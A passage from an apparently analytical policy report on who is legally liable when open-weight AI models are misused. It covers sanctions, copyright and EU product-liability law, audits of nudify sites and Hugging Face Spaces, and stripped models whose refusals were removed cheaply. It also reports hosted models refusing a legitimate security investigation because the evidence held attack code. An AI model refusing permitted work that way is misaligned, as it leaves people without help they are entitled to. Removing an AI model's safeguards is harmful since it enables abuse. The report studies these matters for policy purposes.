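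Willett replied that the fees came from the register, that using a relayer was optional, and that the Treasury had no evidence that any foreigner collected the fees. This is a fair reading of the evidence, but it separates parts of what many users would have experienced as a single service. A user who didn't use a relayer risked exposing the link that the mixer was supposed to hide.

The ruling is also narrower than it may seem. *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (Morgan Lewis, 2024) notes that the users sued only over the immutable contracts. Willett accepted that the developers could disconnect the changeable ones if they chose to comply with sanctions, and he left open whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that the Treasury could sanction. The Treasury could have tried sanctioning only the changeable parts, but in March 2025 it lifted the sanctions on the whole mixer.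 The opinion binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and Congress can change the 1977 law.

An open-weight model fits Willett's reasoning only partly. Each copy is on a disk whose owner can delete the file or refuse to share it, so a single copy looks like property. But nobody can keep everyone else from using the model, and the Treasury had the same difficulty with the pools. Sanctioning the company behind the model would avoid this problem, because the 1977 law plainly covers companies.

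The users had also argued that the sanctions violated their First Amendment right to free speech. They lost that argument in the district court and did not appeal it, so the Fifth Circuit did not decide whether publishing code is protected speech. The Treasury had already narrowed the dispute by confirming that Americans could copy and publish the mixer's code. Developers who publish model weights would probably raise a free-speech defence too, but *Van Loon* does not support it.

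### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Prosecutors can charge a program's developers even when the Treasury cannot sanction the program. In August 2023, US prosecutors charged two of the mixer's founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. In 2025, a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions counts. His retrial is due in April 2027, and a motion for acquittal is pending.

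The prosecution focused largely on the business around the pools. It alleged that the founders ran the website, stood to profit from the fees and knew that hackers were laundering stolen money. These allegations did not depend on anyone owning the pools. But it is unclear from the verdict which of these facts persuaded the jury, and it is still disputed whether people can run a money-transmitting business without ever holding customers' money. Even the relayers never held it, because the pools paid users directly.

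Money transmission rules don't apply to AI models, but the same kinds of conduct could matter under other laws. Someone who runs a website for a model stripped of its safeguards, charges for it and can read customers' requests has a continuing role in how customers use the model and can't easily claim ignorance. Someone who only uploads the weights has no such role and no knowledge of particular crimes.

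### Copyright law from video recorders to internet providers

Copyright has produced the most US litigation against companies whose tools or services other people misuse. The Copyright Act does not define when one person is responsible for another's infringement, so judges have developed two doctrines, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Vicarious liability applies to a business that profits directly from the infringement and could have supervised the infringer, such as the owner of a venue where musicians perform songs without permission. Contributory liability applies to someone who intentionally induces or encourages the infringement. A court may award up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful.

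The Supreme Court has decided three main cases on contributory liability. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes two lower-court rulings issued since the latest of these.

| Case | What the defendant did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sony v. Universal (1984) | Sold Betamax video recorders, which some buyers used to infringe copyright | Not liable |
| MGM v. Grokster (2005) | Distributed file-sharing software and marketed it to users of Napster, a similar program | Liable |
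| Cox v. Sony (March 2026) | Kept selling internet access to customers after repeated piracy notices | Not liable |
| Grecco v. Twitter (March 2026) | Allegedly ignored more than 100 notices about a photographer's images | Case continues |
| Nazemian v. NVIDIA (May 2026) | Allegedly supplied scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books | Case continues |

In the Betamax case, the court held that a seller isn't responsible for buyers' copyright infringement if the device is capable of substantial lawful use. Many people used the video recorder to watch a programme later. Grokster's software also had lawful uses, but the court held that the company could be held liable because it had actively encouraged piracy.

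Cox Communications, an internet provider with millions of customers, received at least 163,148 piracy notices in two years and closed 32 accounts for infringement. A jury awarded $1 billion to the music companies that sued it, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict on 25 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a provider is now liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this by showing that the provider either actively encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Continuing to serve a customer the provider knows is infringing is not enough.

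The Cox decision removes much of the reason for an internet provider to act as a gatekeeper. Someone else had detected the piracy and told Cox which accounts were involved, and Cox could have closed them. In 1998 Congress had given providers an incentive to close such accounts by protecting them from copyright claims if they had a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but warned that providers would now have little reason to seek this protection. Justice Thomas answered in the court's opinion that the 1998 law only created a defence and did not make anyone liable.

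The Twitter ruling came six days later. The judge distinguished the two companies because Cox had at least tried to discourage piracy, whereas Twitter had allegedly done nothing about the notices. This is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's opinion, which Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) reads as holding that even knowing about infringement and doing nothing does not create contributory liability. *The Cox Shock* (2026), a guest essay on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, argues that lower courts will mostly work around the Supreme Court's decision by expanding related doctrines.

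The NVIDIA case matters more for AI developers. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, also distributes a toolkit for training language models. The toolkit has lawful uses, so the authors who sued focused on a few scripts inside it that allegedly served only to fetch and prepare the dataset containing the pirated books. The judge let the claim go ahead because the scripts, taken separately, might have no lawful use. If other courts follow this approach, a developer won't be able to avoid liability for a harmful component by packaging it with a useful product. By the same reasoning, a court might judge a LoRA that draws one copyrighted character separately from the large image model it modifies. But both rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume the allegations are true, and neither company has yet lost its case.

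Cox also left the law on vicarious liability unchanged, because the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case. The appeals court had ruled that the company was not vicariously liable, since customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. An inference provider that charges for each image and can read every request would have a weaker defence, because it earns more when its customers infringe more and could refuse their requests.

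The Cox decision covers only copyright, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when an AI model helps someone commit fraud, injures a user or produces an abuse image. Even trademark law now differs from copyright law, according to the law professor Justin Hughes, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*. Trademark owners can rely on a supplier's "willful blindness", meaning deliberate avoidance of the facts, but Hughes doubts that copyright owners still can.

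### A general model released by a company

In a hypothetical example, a company publishes the weights of a general-purpose language model for free. One user gets the model to reproduce a novel. Another uses it to write a malicious program that deletes a family's photographs.

The company has little to fear in the United States from the copied novel. The model has many lawful uses, and unless the company advertised it as a way to get free books, the Cox decision protects it. (The company may still be liable for its own copying, for instance if it trained the model on pirated books.)

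The loss of the photographs falls under negligence and product liability law, which depends less on intent. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio ruling that a product can be defective because its maker failed to design against foreseeable misuse. California makes a similar argument about foreseeable harm in its 2026 suit against OpenAI over an attack by the company's agents. A developer could reply that a criminal's free choice caused the damage and that the criminal could have used another model just as effectively.

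The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product-liability law, makes some claims easier for injured people by not requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect harmed them. The directive explicitly treats AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers, whether the software runs on a customer's device or on a remote server. EU countries must enforce the directive by 9 December 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024).

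The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so the family's photographs could count if there was no backup. A company could not claim under it for business files wiped by the same program. The family would still have to show that the model was defective. A manufacturer must consider some kinds of misuse, such as a lapse of attention or a child's behaviour, and can't make a dangerous product safe just by adding warnings. Deliberately writing a destructive program goes well beyond these examples, so the family's claim would probably fail. A user who became seriously ill after following the model's medical advice would have a much stronger claim.

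Open release may take a company outside the EU's Product Liability Directive. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and uploading such software to an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* lists the open-source exclusion among the main changes negotiators agreed.

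A company would find it harder than a hobbyist to use the exclusion. The directive also applies to products that a business gives away, for example in a promotional campaign. If the company publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service, a court could reasonably call the release commercial. The exclusion also requires that users be free to run, change and redistribute the software, and some open-weight licences restrict these freedoms. The company might argue that weights are only information, since the directive does not cover the content of digital files or "the mere source code of software". That argument looks weak, because people use weights to run AI systems, which the directive expressly covers.

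Under the directive, a product also stays within the manufacturer's control after the sale for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, and a court judging the product's safety should consider when that control ended. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't install it on other people's machines, and a court could decide either way whether that counts as being able to supply updates. If it doesn't, releasing the weights will relieve the developer of responsibility for some problems that appear later, much as giving up control protected the Tornado Cash pools.

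A regulator can enforce the EU's AI Act before anyone has suffered harm. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Hacker and Holweg explain that developers have additional duties if their model poses "systemic" risks.

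### A model marketed for a crime

Advertising can make a supplier liable for an otherwise lawful tool. A company that promoted an AI model as a way to get unlicensed copies of hit songs would be doing much the same as Grokster did, and the model's other uses would not protect the company. Proving liability is difficult because a seller who knows the law can describe the same model as a "music assistant" and let customers discover the infringing use themselves.

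An amendment to the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and carries the act's highest level of penalties, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026). Consent must be explicit, informed, freely given and specific (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). National law may allow a defence for people who have a legal right to handle abuse material.

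A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to produce such images, as with nudifier apps, which make fake nudes from ordinary photographs. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that, even without that intention, a provider breaks the ban if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures". An app marketed as a photo editor that reliably undresses people on request would therefore also be unlawful, unless it had adequate safeguards.

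Such safeguards are fairly easy to identify for a hosted app, whose operator can refuse certain requests, check images before sending them, and close abusers' accounts. For an open-weight image model, much depends on what "adequate" means. If safeguards that users can easily remove count as adequate, developers can comply without doing much to stop determined abusers. If safeguards have to survive modification, publishing a capable open-weight image model lawfully in the EU may be impossible. A developer might avoid the problem by training the model on data without nudity, but others could use a LoRA to add the ability to generate it.

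The ban also applies to AI "systems", while the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, which usually also has an interface. A nudifier website is clearly a system, but a weights file on a repository may not be one until somebody builds it into an app or program. If courts take this view, the ban will apply mainly to app operators and not to most uploaders.

The legislators' provisional agreement in May 2026 also covered deployers, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A deployer is essentially a professional user, so the ban would cover a business that makes fake nudes with someone else's system. It would not normally cover a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, whose case falls to national criminal law.

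Victims who want compensation may need to rely on another law. The product-liability directive does not cover an invasion of privacy alone, but it does cover psychological harm that a doctor has certified and that may need treatment. If a commercial app contains a free open-source model made outside any business, the injured person can sue the company that built the app but not the model's maker. The directive states this rule explicitly, and it should make app companies more careful about the models they choose, provided that a court can find the companies and they have money to pay damages.

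### An unpaid uploader of a stripped model

A volunteer who removes the refusals from a general-purpose model and posts the result for free is in a stronger legal position than either company. Under US copyright law, the modified model still has substantial lawful uses, and the uploader may have written nothing that encourages infringement. Under the EU directive, a free upload outside any business usually doesn't count as putting a product on the market.

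The AI Act could apply, because a person who changes a general-purpose model enough becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The AI Office's suggested threshold, discussed by Hacker and Holweg, is one third of the computing used to train the original model. If that training cost $30 million, and costs rise in line with computing, a modifier would have to spend about $10 million to reach the threshold. The researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B spent under $200 on computing. By this measure, almost nobody who removes a model's safety training becomes its provider.

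Hacker and Holweg argue that the computing threshold alone should not decide whether a change counts as a substantial modification. They would also ask whether the change creates or significantly increases a risk. Removing refusals by altering the weights would typically meet that test. The test fits the danger better than the threshold does, but it is only their proposal, and regulators would find it harder to apply because someone would have to compare the altered model with the original. It could also burden harmless projects, because even a small amount of retraining for another purpose can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

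The product-liability directive has its own test for a substantial modification, which matters when someone strips a model of its safeguards for a business. Hacker and Holweg link this test to the EU's general product-safety rules. Under those rules, a change is substantial if the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases the risk, and someone other than the end user made it. A business that sells the altered product then legally becomes its manufacturer.

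Read literally, the condition about foresight would mean that stripping an open-weight model is not a substantial change, because stripping is so common that any honest risk assessment would mention it. The business that stripped the model could then argue that it had not become the manufacturer, and the original developer could answer that its own version was safe when released and that the defect came later. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the base model so that experts can test whether a harmful output came from the original or from the modification. This is easy with open weights because the original file is usually still available.

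Claimants may also try to hold the original developer responsible for the stripped version under ordinary negligence law. Hacker and Holweg note that this law can require manufacturers to guard against and warn about foreseeable alteration and misuse. The argument is stronger if the developer could cheaply have made stripping harder and chose not to, and weaker if no known method would have worked for long. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, so much will depend on how each country's courts apply their existing law.

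### When a court can't reach the defendant or the copies

Liability deters people only as far as they have something to lose. The earlier formula for an expected penalty multiplied its size by the chance of having to pay it. For a defendant with few assets, it needs a small correction:

expected penalty = chance of a successful claim × the smaller of the award and the defendant's assets

Suppose a court would award $15 million against anyone who induced the wilful infringement of 100 works, and copyright owners successfully sue one offender in 50. A company with $100 million faces an expected penalty of $300,000. A hobbyist with $2,000 in savings can lose only that amount, so the expected penalty is $40 and would stay the same if the award rose to $1 billion. Only a higher chance of a claim, or a penalty other than money, would deter the hobbyist more. Criminal law can provide both, but police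 must first identify the person, and an anonymous uploader may leave little evidence.

A claimant who wins a case at home against a foreign developer may be unable to collect the money abroad. EU product law partly solves this for physical goods by making businesses closer to the buyer responsible. Latham & Watkins note that the new directive extends liability to online platforms and to fulfilment service providers, the companies that store and ship goods for others. But a user may download a model's weights directly from a foreign repository, without any business in the EU handling the file. If an EU company offers the model as a paid service, the claimant can sue that company.

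A defendant who loses may still have no control over copies already distributed. Grokster's program kept working on users' computers after the company closed. In *Van Loon*, Willett wrote that Tornado Cash would be "powerless to stop" North Korean hackers from using the pools. A court can order an uploader to delete a file from one account, but the order doesn't bind strangers who have already downloaded it.

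An official recall could affect later claims for compensation even if nobody could carry it out. Under the EU directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective should consider a regulator's recall of it, although a recall doesn't create a presumption that it was defective. If a regulator ordered the recall of an open-weight model, people harmed by the model could cite the order in a claim against its developer. The order would also make it harder for an app company that kept offering the model to argue that it had not known of the danger.

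## What audits of model repositories, apps and hosted services find

A company that builds an app on an open-weight model usually downloads the weights from a repository and runs them on rented machines. It also needs a web address, a way to take payments and a place where customers can find it. Any of these suppliers could refuse to serve it, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups checked whether they do. Most of the audits concern nudify sites, which sell AI-made fake nudes of real people. A few large companies serve most of these sites and have often acted only after outsiders complained.

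### From a published file to a user

The developer of an image model might publish its weights by uploading them to a repository, which can reject the file or delete it later. A hobbyist might then download the model, train a LoRA that changes what it can generate, and upload the LoRA too.

Someone who wants to turn the result into an app now needs a machine to run it on. A cloud company that rents out a bare server knows who pays, but it doesn't normally look at what the customer's programs compute. An inference provider runs the model itself, so it receives every request and can refuse any of them. The app also needs a registrar to supply its web address, and usually a delivery company such as Cloudflare to speed up its pages and shield them from attacks. Search engines, advertisements and app stores bring in customers. Any of these companies can drop the app.

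A person who runs the model at home deals with the repository once, and after that with nobody.

Hugging Face has more than one of these roles. It stores models and also hosts Spaces, small web apps that let visitors try a model in their browser for free. Users write most of these apps, but many run on Hugging Face's own machines, and the company can switch those off for everyone at once. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 2.2 billion downloads, describes Hugging Face as the main global platform for open-weight models since 2019. More than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Huang runs Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for about $12.9 billion.

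### Undressing tools on Hugging Face

In June and July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics examined the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026, *Unmoderated by Design*). It used a language model to analyze the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the finished picture, and none checked the user's request or the uploaded photograph.

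The researchers also tested nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked, in six plain words, for the same person topless. Seven complied. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. One request per model can't show how often a model complies, but it does show that a plainly worded request can be enough.

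AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces to find out what people ask for, recording each request and returning only an error message. In a week, the Spaces collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (roughly 650) asked the tool to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 50 requests concerned a minor. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of requests. This fits *Deepfakes on Demand*, which found models of Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

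Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use, but it may be too high as a share of users. Every request failed, and the researchers protected privacy by recording no accounts or internet addresses, so someone who reworded a request ten times would count ten times. People who want to remove a background can also use Gemini or ChatGPT, but those whose requests these services refuse have to look elsewhere. The figure therefore reflects who uses a free, unmoderated tool more than it reflects image editing in general. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

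Some of the missing safeguards would take little work to add. Most of the few Spaces with a check used the ready-made filter for explicit pictures that comes with Stable Diffusion, a family of image models. But that filter also blocks lawful erotic images. In a follow-up note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul explain that a detector for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) has to establish whether the person in the finished picture is still the person in the original. Hugging Face could run that kind of test on a Space before making it public.

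Hugging Face's rules already forbid sexual content made without consent, so the audit mainly exposed weak enforcement. The company had earlier removed only some of the deepfake models whose links journalists sent it, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. France's high commissioner for children referred the audit's findings to the European Commission, a police reporting service and the French media regulator, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. A letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked what review Hugging Face does before a hosted tool goes public.

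A Space that digitally undresses people is plainly an AI system under the EU's new ban, but it is less clear whether its provider is the volunteer who wrote it or the company whose machines run it.

### Stripped language models

Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their trained refusals. That is about 0.2% of all models on the site. The count could be too high or too low, because uploaders choose their own tags and may post several versions of one model. If Hugging Face began deleting models by tag, uploaders would presumably stop using the tags.

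The site's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or write malicious code. A stripped model isn't necessarily designed for any of these. The one that Hugging Face removed in October had a name that advertised it for cyberattacks, but others that remained were advertised similarly, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had treated them differently. If the advertising was the reason, an uploader can comply by rewriting the description without changing the weights.

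Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the result is merely a model that answers questions. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could strip a model themselves but objected to distributing stripped models on a mass scale. His distinction is important for people with little skill, because stripping a model costs little but requires know-how, and downloading a stripped one does not.

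### Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5

At the end of August 2024, the official Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared. Runway had published this image model in 2022, and Stanford researchers later found hundreds of child abuse images in a large dataset used in training it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), two campaigners describe asking Hugging Face, shortly before the page disappeared, why it still offered the model. The model had been downloaded more than 6 million times in the preceding month, more than any other image generator on the site. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model, and Runway did not comment. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that one of the campaigners had also written to Runway a few days earlier.

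A volunteer group had a replacement on the same site by 7 September. Its page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, showed 3.77 million downloads in a snapshot from April 2025 and 2.36 million by November 2025. If these are monthly figures, like the earlier one, this single copy had about 60% of the original's downloads in April, seven months after the removal. The later decline may have little to do with the removal, since the model was several generations out of date. The counts also include downloads by programs that fetch the file automatically.

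Other copies are exact. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a file whose checksum, according to its page, matches Runway's original, and lists 1,098 models made from it. When a user complained on Hugging Face's forum that the official page returned an error, the reply to aki0327 in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* pointed to the volunteers' copy. In August 2026, two years after the removal, flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* still offered another copy.

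So the removal mostly broke a link, but it was a weak test of what a repository can do because Hugging Face never tried to keep the model off its site. The company had considered doing so in an earlier dispute over who owned the rights to the model. In the discussion thread *Legal issue(s)*, it marked the page as disputed, said it was waiting for a formal legal request and reserved the right to disable it.

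A repository that wanted to keep a file out could check the checksum of every upload against those of banned files. This would stop exact copies such as Comfy-Org's but miss a copy in which someone had changed a single number, so the repository would also have to compare the weights themselves. It would then have to decide what to do about the thousand or more models descended from the original, many of them harmless.

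### Websites that sell fake nudes

The largest audit of nudify sites is the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). It found 181 sites that let users upload a photograph of a real person and get back a sexual image or video. Between December 2025 and March 2026 they received an average of 40 million unique visitors a month. (Somebody who used three of the sites probably counts three times.)

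These counts don't show how fast the trade is growing. In 2023 the research company Graphika counted 24 million monthly visitors to 34 sites. The ten largest sites in Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* had just over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. The institute's top ten had about 54 million a month a few months later, but it included general photo and video editors that lack safeguards, and many of their visitors may never have used them to make nude images.

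Prices start at about $1 a picture, and subscriptions commonly cost $10 to $20 a month. One site claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions to people who sent it customers, at up to 40% of the resulting sales. If so, those customers alone spent at least $6.5 million.

A year earlier, Lakatos and a colleague had audited 85 nudify sites for the publication Indicator and found them dependent on large American companies. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reports that 62 of the sites used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Together, the two audits help show what would happen if each supplier refused to serve the sites.

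| Service | Leading supplier | Share of sites | Likely effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering pages and blocking attacks | Cloudflare | 58% of 181 | A slower, more exposed site until it finds another supplier |
| Hosting the visible part of the site | Vercel | 16% of 181 | The site has to move its pages |
| Registering the web address | Namecheap | 36% of 181 | If the registrar suspends the address, the site needs a new one |
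| Signing customers in | Google | 62% of 85 | Customers have to create a separate account |

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue concludes that action by a few suppliers could disrupt a large part of the trade, but sites could quickly switch to others unless the suppliers acted together. It found no sign that the companies knew about these customers. The table leaves out the machines that generate the pictures. Auditors could see which company delivers a web page, but a site can send its requests on to a cloud company or an inference provider that outsiders never see. The company that runs the model may be harder for a site to replace than Cloudflare.

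The institute matched icons, server addresses and contact emails and found at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator. Some operators kept several web addresses, apparently in case they lost one, as booter operators did. Four fifths of the domain registrations hid the owner's name. One of the busiest sites had a company in England and another in Belize, and its terms of service specified Estonian law. The company that collected customers' money was separate from the one that provided the service, which would complicate any claim for damages.

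Some sites displayed a familiar card checkout but passed the money through an intermediary that converted it to cryptocurrency. A test purchase like those that exposed the spam sellers' banks would then lead to the intermediary's bank, which may also serve many honest customers. Other sites accepted Telegram Stars, credits that users of the messaging app can buy through Apple's or Google's app store.

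### Whether closed sites and apps come back

San Francisco's city attorney sued a group of nudify sites in August 2024, ABC News reported. A year later, Lakatos found that some sites had closed under pressure from lawsuits, regulators and platforms, but that the trade as a whole had adapted. Clothoff, one of the sites journalists have covered most, still had 1.98 million visits to its main address in October 2025. Unlike the booter research, these snapshots of the whole market don't follow individual sites from closure to return, so they can't show how long a typical closure lasts.

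British age checks are another sign that a rule aimed at the sites themselves achieves little. Since July 2025, British law has required sites with pornography to verify that visitors are adults. On 1 April 2026, 163 of the 181 sites were accessible from Britain, and only two of those checked visitors' ages.

App stores, which can check an app before listing it, had more success. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. The institute infers that both companies had taken action, though it doesn't say whether the makers later returned under other names.

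Advertising has been harder to stop. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, promised in June 2025 to crack down on nudify services but ran more than 25,000 advertisements for them that year, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*. One of the apps advertised had over 100,000 downloads from Google's app store. Some other advertisements led to services that didn't produce nudes and were probably scams.

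Even a complete advertising ban would have a limited direct effect. Of the visits to the ten largest sites, 52% were direct, 25% came from search results, 16% from links on other websites, 4% from social media and 3% from display advertisements. These shares probably understate the importance of search and advertising, because a customer who discovers a site through Google may type its address the next time. Removing nudify sites from search results should therefore do more to keep newcomers away than to stop regular customers.

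### The memory and money a model needs

How much use has to pass through a company depends on the size of the model. A parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights, and a computer can store each one more or less precisely. The memory required for the weights is:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Storing a trillion-parameter model at four bits per parameter takes 500 gigabytes and slightly reduces its accuracy. Running it takes perhaps a fifth more memory to hold the text it is processing, or 600 gigabytes in all. Many very large models use only a small part of their weights for each word, which reduces the computation but not the memory, because the next word may need a different part.

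A data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory has less than a quarter of what the model needs, so running it takes at least five chips. Cloud companies often rent out such chips in servers of eight. The table assumes a rent of $3 per chip per hour, electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and a home internet connection of 100 megabits per second. Actual prices vary a good deal.

| | Language model, 1 trillion parameters | Language model, 30 billion parameters | Stable Diffusion 1.5, about 1 billion parameters |
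|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per parameter | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Size of the weights | 500 GB | 15 GB | 2 GB |
| Suitable machine | Rented server with eight chips | Home computer with a 24 GB graphics card | Ordinary laptop with a modest graphics card |
| Cost of running it | $24 an hour | About 10 cents an hour in electricity | A few cents an hour or less |
| Time to download it | 11 hours | 20 minutes | Under 3 minutes |

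Renting the server all month would cost about $17,500. A home user could instead buy a computer with enough ordinary memory, but it would answer much more slowly.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the danger of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because the models take so much computing power and expertise to run. (Z.ai, which publishes such models, helped to write the framework.) The expertise may be the bigger obstacle, since a criminal who needs the server for ten hours at $24 an hour pays $240.

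Because of the hardware required, running these models usually involves someone else's data centre. Inference providers are cheaper for ordinary users because many of them share a server. If 1,000 subscribers share the server in the example, each has to cover only $17.50 a month. But the provider can read their requests. A criminal who wants privacy can pay more to rent a bare server, where the cloud company sees the account and payment but not the conversation. Rules for inference providers would therefore reach most casual users of the largest models but miss some of the most dangerous users, unless cloud companies also had to check who rents large servers.

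AI models that run on home computers are weaker than the best closed models. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. A model that fits on a home computer can't be better than the best open-weight model of any size, so it should trail by at least as much. This lag would hamper someone planning a sophisticated cyberattack, but only temporarily, because each year's small models tend to match larger ones from a year or two before.

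The lag hardly matters for fake nudes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on a laptop, and people were still downloading it millions of times a month three years after its release. Yet nudify sites have tens of millions of visitors who could make the same pictures at home for almost nothing. Most of them evidently find it more convenient to pay, or to use a limited free trial, than to install the software, so they go through companies that could refuse them.

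### When an inference provider refuses

In December 2023, 404 Media reported that staff at OctoML, which ran Civitai's image generator, had worried about generating images that "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML then installed a filter. When 404 Media requested a picture of a nude woman, the site displayed a message that OctoML had blocked the request, according to *Civitai and OctoML introduce radical new measures to stop abuse*. Within days, OctoML had ended its relationship with Civitai, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023).

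The filter applied to every user of the generator, including those who wanted lawful nudes, and nobody could avoid it by downloading a different file from the same site and running it on the generator. But Civitai was still selling image generation in 2025, so it had found other machines. OctoML might have done more good by keeping the filter in place than by ending the contract, because Civitai then had to find another supplier, whose rules may have been looser.

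Hosted models also refuse some legitimate requests. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that when the company's security staff gave the evidence to leading hosted models, the models' safeguards rejected it because it contained attack code. The staff investigated with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead.

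### Does deleting model files achieve anything?

Mark MacCarthy, a former Visa executive, questioned the duties of payment companies in 2010 but is more willing to put duties on repositories. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government should be able to ban an open-weight model that fails a safety assessment. He argues that American law can reach both the sites where people get weights, such as Hugging Face, and the Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers where they run them. He thinks a ban would push the model underground, where most companies and ordinary users would not follow. He also quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who disagrees and thinks weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans.

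Peng is right about small models, but a trillion-parameter model takes most people half a day to download and needs a server to run, so many fewer people will have a working copy before a ban. Companies with fast connections can still download one in an hour or two, and a few copies are enough to keep the model in existence.

File sharing could then replace the repository. 0dev's *Torrenting emerges as a legal decentralized alternative for downloading AI models*, a post on a small technology site, describes two services that offer model weights through BitTorrent. One uses Hugging Face's servers as a source for the files. If Hugging Face deleted a model, that service would depend on its users' copies. Popular models would probably survive this way, but obscure LoRAs might not.

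In the cases that seem to show that deletion is pointless, the same or similar models were still available on Hugging Face, the largest repository in the world. When Runway's page disappeared, copies were on Hugging Face. When Civitai banned models of real people, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media found. When Hugging Face removed one stripped model, similar ones stayed up. Nobody in these cases had to search an underground site or learn to use file-sharing software. The cases are good evidence that a removal by one owner or one smaller site achieves little, but they don't show what would happen if all the main repositories refused a model and kept checking for copies.

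The evidence from piracy suggests that such a joint refusal would deter many casual users, though no one has tried it on a widely used AI model. It would have the most effect on large models that people cannot easily run themselves, provided that inference providers also refused to run them. For small image models already on thousands of disks, stopping the hosted services looks more promising than deleting the files. Hugging Face could start with the Spaces on its own machines, since removing a Space leaves its users without a working copy.

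Hugging Face's prospective owner has not promised stricter rules. When Huang announced the purchase, he wrote that the platform would remain open to the whole industry and support open-weight models "from every model builder".

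## What sanctions and export controls have done to open AI models

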